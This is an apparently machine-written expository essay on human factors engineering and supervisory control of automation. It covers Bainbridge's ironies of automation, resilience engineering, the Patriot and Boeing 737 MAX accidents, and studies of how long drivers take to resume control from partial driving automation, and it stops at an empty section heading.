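# Human factors engineering and resilience in automated systems: when people can act, and how feedback shapes their trust

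## Human factors engineering and the job of supervising a machine

Human factors engineering is the design of tools, machines, jobs and workplaces to suit what people can and cannot do. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who helped found the field, described it in 1991 as applying information about human abilities and limitations to design "for safe, comfortable, and effective human use". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists his definition with those of government agencies, some of which treat "ergonomics" as another name for the same work. The field covers things as simple as a toothbrush, but a large part of it concerns operators, the people responsible for an automated system while it runs. They include pilots, control-room staff, drivers, and now the users of AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own).

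### From levers to supervision

Early work in the field dealt with the design of controls. In 1943 Chapanis, then an army lieutenant, investigated why pilots of several American aircraft kept retracting their wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Roscoe (1997) recounts in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that the two controls sat side by side and were in most cases identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, where the controls sat apart and moved differently, copilots never made the mistake. Fitting a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control stopped the error among pilots of the modified aircraft.

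Roscoe wrote largely from memory, half a century later, and may have made the story neater than the events were. But Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, two other military psychologists, reached the same view from pilots' reports. Practically all army pilots, whatever their experience or skill, told them that they sometimes made errors with cockpit controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). More training is unlikely to prevent errors that even experienced pilots make, and Fitts and Jones recommended changing the controls.

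Computers then changed the operator's job. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) divided the field's history into three waves. In the first, designers worked on displays and controls. In the second, they studied the whole control loop, because a pilot's movements and an aircraft's responses affect each other and are hard to understand separately. The third wave came with computers that could run a process themselves while a person directed and supervised them. Sheridan and Hennessy admitted that designers were "neophytes" with this last kind of system.

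The third kind of work is called supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task while a person watches, adjusts and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy took the term from the supervision of staff, where a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions, then report back a summary. Similarly, the operator of an automated plant plans what the machine should do, instructs it, monitors it while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result to plan better next time. The operator repeats the monitoring and adjusting in a quick cycle, but applies the lessons to planning only at long intervals.

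Like a manager, the operator of a supervisory system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, because the system is complex and acts partly on its own. Even if the displays showed everything, the operator might not be able to take it all in. For Chapanis it was enough that a pilot could tell two levers apart, but an operator who may touch nothing for hours has to know what the machine is doing and recognise when to step in.

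### Automation and the three types of control

Automation is any device or system that does all or part of something a person used to do or conceivably could do. In *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) quote this definition from earlier research. It covers both a thermostat and a language model, and it makes automation a matter of degree. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

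Most discussions of safety need fewer than ten levels. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses three types of control, which differ in what a person can do about the machine's next action.

An operator is in the loop when the machine stops and waits for approval. A spell checker works this way if it underlines a doubtful word but changes nothing until the writer picks a replacement. An operator is on the loop when the machine acts unless someone stops it. Lift doors, for example, close by themselves unless someone presses the "door open" button for a late passenger. An operator is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time. Scharre's example is a thermostat heating an empty house, whose owner learns how it behaved only after coming home.

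If the owner were at home, the same thermostat would be on the loop. The type of control therefore depends on circumstances as well as design, and above all on whether a person is present and how quickly things go wrong. Scharre made the related point that the operator of a supervised machine can intervene in principle, but needs time to notice a failure, understand it and work out what to do, while the machine goes on doing damage.

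SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, numbers the levels of driving automation from 0, where the driver does all the sustained driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. Level 2, partial driving automation, handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself without needing the driver to take over, but only under limited conditions.

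Partial driving automation puts the driver on the loop. The car steers without waiting for permission and keeps steering until the driver brakes or turns the wheel. This relieves the driver of the manual work of steering but not of the need to pay attention.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why that division of labour tends to go badly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one would expect. Engineers automate a plant to remove an unreliable operator, but end up depending on the operator more.

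She argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Operators are still left with whatever tasks the designer cannot think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the hard parts harder.

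What remains falls under two heads: watching for failures, and dealing with them.

Bainbridge pointed to laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Detecting rare abnormalities therefore requires an automatic alarm. But someone has to notice when the alarm itself is broken, and an operator will not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

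A deeper difficulty, which still applies, is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions in real time by redoing them. The plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. Bainbridge called supervising such decisions "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear how useful that judgement is now.

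When the automation fails, the operator has to take over, but physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process oscillates around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so.

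These problems arise at the worst time. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average. Bainbridge suggested short periods of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, simulator practice, though she warned that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

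Her paper reported no new experiment. It argued from other people's findings, some of which favored automation. Two researchers she cited found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. The ironies therefore concern what happens to the person the designer has kept as a safeguard, and don't amount to a case against automation.

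### How far the ironies still hold

Later evidence mostly supports Bainbridge. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, also reviewed accident reports, including one on the cruise ship Crown Princess. Two senior officers gave the ship's automatic navigation system the wrong sea state. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limits to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The mate saw the ship turning harder and harder, switched to manual steering and set off a series of growing swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were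 injured. The swings closely matched the oscillation Bainbridge had predicted. The accident is not clear evidence of faded skill, however, because the mate did not know what settings the others had entered and could hardly have worked out the cause in the time he had.

Reviewers have returned to Bainbridge's paper about once a decade. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Strauch agreed, but reported that accidents had become much rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, while by 2017 several years could pass without a fatal one. Strauch attributed this to more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, and systems that warn crews of high ground or other aircraft.

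Those gains are real, but several of them come from keeping the operator from having to handle an emergency, and they leave the problems with monitoring largely unsolved. Airliners crashed on landing in 1984, 2009 and 2013 after their crews failed to monitor their airspeed, which they believed an automatic throttle was controlling. Strauch found the repetition remarkable in an industry that studies its accidents so closely.

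Researchers have so far reached much the same conclusion about AI. Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's warnings still apply and that AI adds new difficulties, partly because it takes over mental work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extended the argument to agents, whose users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. This is a position paper, and it describes the evidence that agents weaken their overseers' abilities as still emerging.

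Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise a different objection, to the field itself. *The ironies of 'human factors'* accepts Bainbridge's ironies but criticises human factors engineers for having, ever since Fitts, compared people with machines by standards that suit machines and treated human variability as a defect. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this variability keeps systems going. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams whose new patient monitor did not suit their work. The teams devised an elaborate routine, which no designer had planned for, to set up the monitor's screen before every operation. Without it, they could not have followed rapid changes in blood pressure.

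### Four conditions

Bainbridge explained why a person kept in reserve so often fails, and Hollnagel and Dekker why designers can't simply do without one. Both are talking about resilience, the ability of a whole system, people included, to keep working or recover when something happens that its design did not foresee. A person adds resilience to an automated system only if four conditions hold:

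1. The operator has the time and the means to act before the harm is done.
2. The operator knows the machine: what it can do, where it is likely to fail, and what it is doing now.
3. The operator's trust, meaning the attitude that the machine will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and matters, rises and falls with the machine's actual reliability. Trust influences reliance, which is behaviour: using the machine's output or leaving it in control.
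4. The operator gets feedback that keeps this knowledge and this trust up to date, both while the machine is running and afterwards, when it becomes clear whether the machine was right. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that poor feedback, rather than too much automation, was the real trouble with automated systems.

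## What people add when automation fails

Resilience is different from reliability and robustness. A power line is reliable if it seldom fails in ordinary weather, and robust if it also stays up in the storms its engineers planned for. A power network is resilient if, in a storm nobody planned for, it can keep power on at the hospital and restore it quickly to everyone else. An automated system can be both reliable and robust and still cope badly with surprises, which are the main reason some people want to keep a person in charge of it.

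### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, helped to start resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprises. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (2015), he sorted engineers' uses of the word "resilience" into four concepts.

One meaning of resilience is rebound, the return to normal after a shock. In an electricity network, this depends on crews who can reach failed equipment quickly and fix it. Another is robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances, which a utility might gain by replacing wooden power poles with composite ones. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives both examples and notes that rebound and robustness can conflict, since composite poles cost more and make recovery harder.

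Woods's work centres on graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity when events push it past its limits. An emergency department does this when it brings in new resources and changes its priorities after a major accident. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the edge of what the system can handle. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, links brittleness to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up the capacity a system needs to respond to the next event.

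The remaining meaning of resilience is sustained adaptability, the ability to keep stretching as conditions change over the years. Woods (2018) notes in *Resilience is a Verb* that web companies need it because their services keep growing, and that outages are common even at the best of them.

An operator who takes over from a failing machine supplies graceful extensibility and some rebound. Engineers can supply much of the robustness without an operator, but Woods argues that the more closely they tune a system to the conditions they expect, the more fragile it becomes in other conditions. Its average performance improves, but large collapses make up a growing share of its failures. If he is right, operators will have to step in less often as automation improves, but they will still be needed.

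### Respond, monitor, anticipate, learn

Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, listed four abilities of a resilient organisation. Most of his examples are of organisations that fell short.

Responding means knowing what to do and being able to do it. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had emergency equipment with redundant controls for sealing its well, but the well stayed open when the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers. Monitoring means knowing what to look for. Hospitals' patient safety indicators count harm that patients have already suffered, but safety depends on preventing errors or catching them in time.

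Anticipation requires a sound idea of what to expect, which long experience doesn't guarantee. In 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, admitted that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works, after 40 years of evidence that it worked exceptionally well. To learn, an organisation has to understand what happened, but investigations of the same accident can reach different conclusions. After the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery, BP's own investigators mainly blamed human malfunctioning, the workplace safety regulator found more than 300 violations, and a later panel pointed to corporate safety culture. Hollnagel argues that investigators usually find what they look for, and that their findings shape what the organisation learns.

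These abilities depend on one another. In the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2015), Hollnagel argued that responding depends most of all on learning, since an organisation that never learns keeps responding the same way as conditions change. He refused to call systems such as automatic collision avoidance "safety nets" because they do not develop on their own. A lone operator can monitor and respond, but learning and anticipating are largely the organisation's job.

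Threats also vary in how much improvisation they demand. Hollnagel borrows Ron Westrum's distinction between regular threats (such as medication errors), irregular threats (such as the explosion aboard Apollo 13), and events that almost nobody could have imagined (such as Chernobyl). Standard responses, which a machine can often carry out, suit regular threats, but Apollo 13 needed people who could improvise.

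Accident statistics show little of what people add when automation fails. Hollnagel's chapter *RAG* holds that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. The evidence of people's contribution comes mainly from cases, which can mislead.

### Normal accidents and the circuit breaker

Surprises occur even when engineers are careful. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* blames a combination of complex interactions and tight coupling. According to the summary on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, interactions are complex when no single operator can immediately foresee an action's consequences. Coupling is tight when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time, so trouble in one part can spread before anyone steps in.

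Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

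Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable sooner or later, not frequent. That makes his theory hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the accident has not happened yet. The US Navy's record, which Scharre cites, counts against a fatalistic reading. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced the SUBSAFE safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine. But Perrow warned that precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

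Designers can also loosen the coupling, and Scharre argues that placing a person between one machine action and the next does this. He compares the person to a circuit breaker in a financial market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American share prices, lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. According to the first official report, which other researchers dispute, a program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices drop too quickly. These rules can keep a bad trade from setting off many others, though they do nothing about the first one.

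Scharre imagines a drone that attacks enemy radars but has a fault that makes it mistake friendly radars for hostile ones. If a person must approve each target, that person can halt the attacks once the fault appears, perhaps after a single mistaken strike. Without that approval, the drone can keep firing until it runs out of missiles, and so can every other drone with the same software. People also make mistakes, but thousands of people are very unlikely to all make the same one.

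Market circuit breakers are an imperfect comparison for human intervention because they are themselves automatic. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. A person adds something only by using the pause to notice that the machine is wrong, since a machine could provide the pause itself, for instance through a rule that no launcher may fire twice within ten minutes.

### The operator's three roles

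Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can have in using a weapon. The essential operator is someone without whom the machine cannot do the task. The moral agent judges whether the task is worth doing. The fail-safe steps in when the machine fails or circumstances change.

An American air crew over Serbia in 1999 filled all these roles at once. They were steering a guided weapon towards a suspected radar, using the picture from its sensor. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The weapon could not have hit anything accurately without the officer, who also decided that the target did not justify hitting a church and called off the attack in time.

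Automation can take over one of these roles and leave the others to people. One example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software sets a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. In theory it could complete an engagement without anyone's help, but its designers kept an operator in the loop. According to one operator whom Scharre quotes, operators check that the target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then press a button to authorise the shot, without doing any aiming themselves.

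The person in C-RAM is therefore no longer an essential operator but still serves as a fail-safe. Software and the human operator both protect friendly aircraft, and using both helps because they have different weaknesses. Software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person can, while a person may recognise a situation that the programmers never considered. Scharre considers this the best arrangement in principle, but he gives no figures on how often operators have refused a shot or how often they were right to. There is also not always time to ask them, and at least 30 countries have similar defences with modes that fire without waiting for approval.

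### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Military doctrine required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to headquarters. Petrov thought that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense and that the new computer system was probably at fault, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

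Scharre argues that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. That was a fair point in 2016 about software that follows fixed rules. Current AI models can weigh this kind of context, so flexible judgement no longer distinguishes people from machines as clearly as it did. This change weakens the argument about copies less, because a thousand copies of one model still have the same faults.

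How much Petrov prevented is uncertain, because the warning system could not launch anything and nobody knows what headquarters would have done with a report of an attack during a period of high tension. He also assumed that an American attack would not begin with only a few missiles, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that did. His decision shows that a person can catch an error by knowing something that the machine's designers left out, but a single case does not show how often officers in his position would do so.

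### Two Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operators with direct control over a weapon did worse. The American Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, where it fires unless the operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. He thought the logic borrowed from Safeguard was too brittle for the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot operates and where misidentification is much more likely.

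On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado aircraft as a radar-homing missile. A separate system for recognising friendly aircraft should have corrected this but failed, as it had in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so its operator was the last safeguard. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

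In response, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which left the automation running but unable to fire. On 2 April, interference between radars produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, Hawley explains, the interceptor's own seeker found a nearby US Navy F-18, whose pilot was killed.

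The standby rule supports Perrow's warning about precautions. Commanders introduced it to get a second look before each launch, but it gave an ordinary order to get ready the effect of an order to fire.

Scharre nevertheless sees the episode as evidence for human control. People failed to prevent either loss, but they stopped the errors from multiplying. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over a war zone with 60 Patriot batteries, giving the batteries perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. He argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

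In Hawley's account, the circuit breaker was largely commanders acting between incidents, and much less the crews at the consoles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot, and the units launched nothing more during the invasion. The order also weakened their defence against ballistic missiles, because getting approval would often have taken longer than a missile's flight. Hawley considers it luck that Patriot had no more of them to shoot at.

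Even the commanders did not prevent every incident. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar without killing anyone. The claim that the commanders averted a disaster is also a guess. Scharre concedes that the events behind the F-18's loss were so unusual that they probably would not have recurred. He bases his argument on the Tornado, because its causes could easily have combined again.

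### The case against relying on a person

People also start accidents. Someone at Three Mile Island left a valve closed. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged in 2009, the pilots took over an airliner that was flying normally and stalled it. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. A person added as a safeguard can fail, so the designer must show that this person will catch more errors than they introduce.

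Petrov's success and the Patriot crews' failures can't settle that question, because people remember such cases selectively. Petrov became the subject of a 2014 documentary, *The Man Who Saved the World*, but an operator who wrongly overrides a machine and causes only a short delay gets no such attention.

But selective memory also leads us to underestimate what people add. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, observe that hindsight has dominated safety work, which usually starts from something that has gone wrong. Everyday rescues are almost invisible, according to Woods, because people who handle trouble well make it look easy. When something goes wrong, managers tend to blame staff for departing from the plan and demand that they follow it more strictly, which discourages the initiative that the rescues depended on. Famous rescues and accident reports fall far short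 of a fair count, which would include every occasion when an operator could have stepped in, even those when it was best to leave the machine alone.

The Patriot cases most directly support the objection that a supervisor may be present and add nothing. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and Hawley says in practice it could mean little more than a "warm body" at the control station. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automated one, whatever its official mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to believe that the automatic mode worked well, and it gave its crews less training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper.

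Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own foresight, but a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's identifications, but it has not made their training much longer. Hawley doubts that longer training would be enough, and now thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army's board of inquiry was stricter in the F-18 case and recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, for failing to abort the missile after launch.

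## When a person can still act

An officer can be at fault for failing to abort a missile only if there was time to abort it. To intervene in any system, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all before harm becomes unavoidable. That point usually comes before the harm itself, so a driver who brakes a metre from a wall acts before the crash but too late to prevent it.

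An operator can complete one stage quickly and fail at the next. According to Scharre, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed only 11 seconds to work out that the autopilot had disengaged because of a loss of airspeed readings. They still had minutes left, but they kept misinterpreting the aircraft's behaviour until it crashed, partly because the displays were poor and the automation was hard to follow.

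### Damage potential

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the amount of damage a failing machine could do before a person corrects it. This grows with the hazard of the task and with the time from failure to correction. The hazard depends on what the machine does and where. A faulty self-driving car is more hazardous than a broken toaster, and more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre also counts rate of fire, ammunition and range. A bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

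Putting a person on the loop reduces damage potential only if that person can act soon enough. An inattentive driver in dense traffic at motorway speed has a steering wheel within reach, but Scharre calls this "merely the illusion of control". In a slow car, an attentive driver with the same controls may not prevent the first collision but can stop the car before it hits more pedestrians.

### A worked example

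Simple physics gives an estimate of how much time a driver has. The figures below are illustrative, but the situation resembles two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system. A car is travelling at 33.4 m/s (74.7 mph) and is 150 m from a stopped vehicle that its software has failed to recognise. Full braking slows the car by 7 m/s every second.

A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. Here that is 33.4² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 80 m. The driver therefore has 70 m in which to respond, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds. All four stages have to fit into that time, even though the collision is 4.5 seconds away.

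| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 50 m | Stops about 20 m short |
| 2.1 s | 70 m | Stops just in time |
| 2.5 s | 84 m | Hits at about 14 m/s (30 mph) |
| 3 s | 100 m | Hits at about 20 m/s (45 mph) |

A delay of up to 2.1 seconds does no harm. After that, the energy of the crash rises in proportion to the extra delay, and a driver who is a tenth of a second late hits the vehicle at about 7 m/s. The calculation leaves out steering around the vehicle, which might save a late driver or cause a different crash. It also generously assumes that the driver can see 150 m ahead and brakes at full force immediately.

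Pilots usually have more time to act than drivers. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) wrote that the crew of an airliner some six miles up may have several minutes to sort out a problem, while a car's driver has one or two seconds. He added that many pilots practise emergencies in a simulator every six months, while most drivers get no further training after passing their test. Supervising partial driving automation is therefore harder than supervising a plane's automation, and drivers are less prepared to do it.

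### How long drivers take

Take-over time is the time from when the car asks the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, to when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds.

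The individual average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the experiments differed in what drivers had to do and how long they had to do it. In one, drivers took 0.87 seconds to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people take longer when they have more time. Drivers who are in no hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a driver with a long take-over time might have been able to act faster.

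Urgent situations are therefore a better guide to what drivers can do. The average was 2.25 seconds in these situations and 3.95 seconds where there was little urgency. Even at 2.25 seconds, the driver in the worked example would hit the stopped vehicle at about 8 m/s (18 mph).

Some studies tested the same task under two conditions, which gives a better idea of causes. Drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take over on average. Drivers taking over for the second time were a second faster than on their first attempt. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect. In related work, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the hands from another task back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

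*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) broadly supports the findings on time and practice. Its models were built from 753 simulated take-overs and checked against 729 from other experiments. The most important factors in them were the time available, traffic density and repetition. What else the driver was doing explained little, so the evidence on distraction is less settled than the large effect of handheld devices suggests.

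These averages probably make taking over look easier than it is. In many experiments, the same people took over repeatedly and got faster with practice. The averages also left out participants who never responded. Safety depends on the slowest drivers, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that a significant share of drivers need much longer than the average.

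The time drivers take to resume control can vary widely when they are under no time pressure. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to monitor the automation or to read a newspaper until the car told them to resume control. The readers were slower and varied more. Response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. A system designed around the average response time would give many of these drivers too little time.

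Simulators may also make people slower than they would be on the road, since nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 take-overs from four vehicle manufacturers, from which they calculated an average take-over time of just 1.14 seconds. The differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any exact time.

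### From touching the wheel to steady driving

Take-over time measures when drivers begin to act, but they may not yet have the car under stable control. Liang and colleagues distinguish putting a hand on the wheel, which can be almost a reflex, from the first deliberate input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

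In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers resumed control when automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds, on a three-lane motorway with gentle curves. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

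For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, the drivers made few steering corrections. They then overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. They did better when they could predict the handover. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, their gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

A driver may still be able to brake for an obstacle within 40 seconds, because an emergency stop needs much less fine control than the ordinary motorway driving that Merat and colleagues studied after a handover. But a driver who has to steer around an obstacle through traffic needs some of that fine control immediately.

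Reacting faster is not always better, either. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter take-over times to harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Haste may explain part of this, but dangerous situations also force drivers to respond quickly and cause more crashes however drivers respond. The same review associates urgent requests with longer take-over times, whereas Zhang and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis found shorter ones.

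### Faster than anyone can react

Some machines act too fast for a person to approve each action, even with practice. The flash crash of May 2010 lasted minutes, but its trades came far too quickly for anyone to check each one. According to the official report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-frequency trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index in one 14-second period, or nearly 2,000 a second. Their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts, because they were mostly passing the same ones back and forth.

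A trader watching this could have switched a program off, but only after thousands of trades. At such speeds, a person can decide beforehand which trades a program may make and when it must stop, and can review the results afterwards. While the program is trading, the person is in practice out of the loop, even with a hand on the switch.

### Authority, means and skill

Operators with plenty of time may still be unable to help. They also need the authority to overrule the machine, a working means of doing so, and the skill to use it.

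A person may have the means to act but lack the authority. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, crews had working launchers but could not fire without the Air Force's permission. In cars, the software may override the driver. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), Norman asked what should happen if a car's software calculated that accelerating past a danger was safest while the driver was pressing the brake. He pointed out that braking systems already responded to what the designer thought the driver intended rather than to the driver's exact movements.

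To intervene, a person must be able to affect the machine as well as see what it is doing. If a phone app only displayed the temperature of an empty house, the owner could watch the thermostat fail but could not stop it.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how being able to intervene may not be enough. The aircraft's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

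On three flights, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS although the aircraft's angle was normal. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares how the crews responded. On the first, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut off electrical power to the stabiliser. He switched it back on, the problem returned, and he cut it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

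The aircraft's next flight had a different crew and the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots repeatedly countered it but did not fully counter the last few movements. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cutout switches, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down. The switches disconnected the pilots' own electric controls along with MCAS, so the pilots could no longer use electric power to move the stabiliser back. They had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight recorder showed that about half a minute before impact the pilots briefly moved the stabiliser electrically twice, which suggests that they had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

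### What Boeing assumed about pilots

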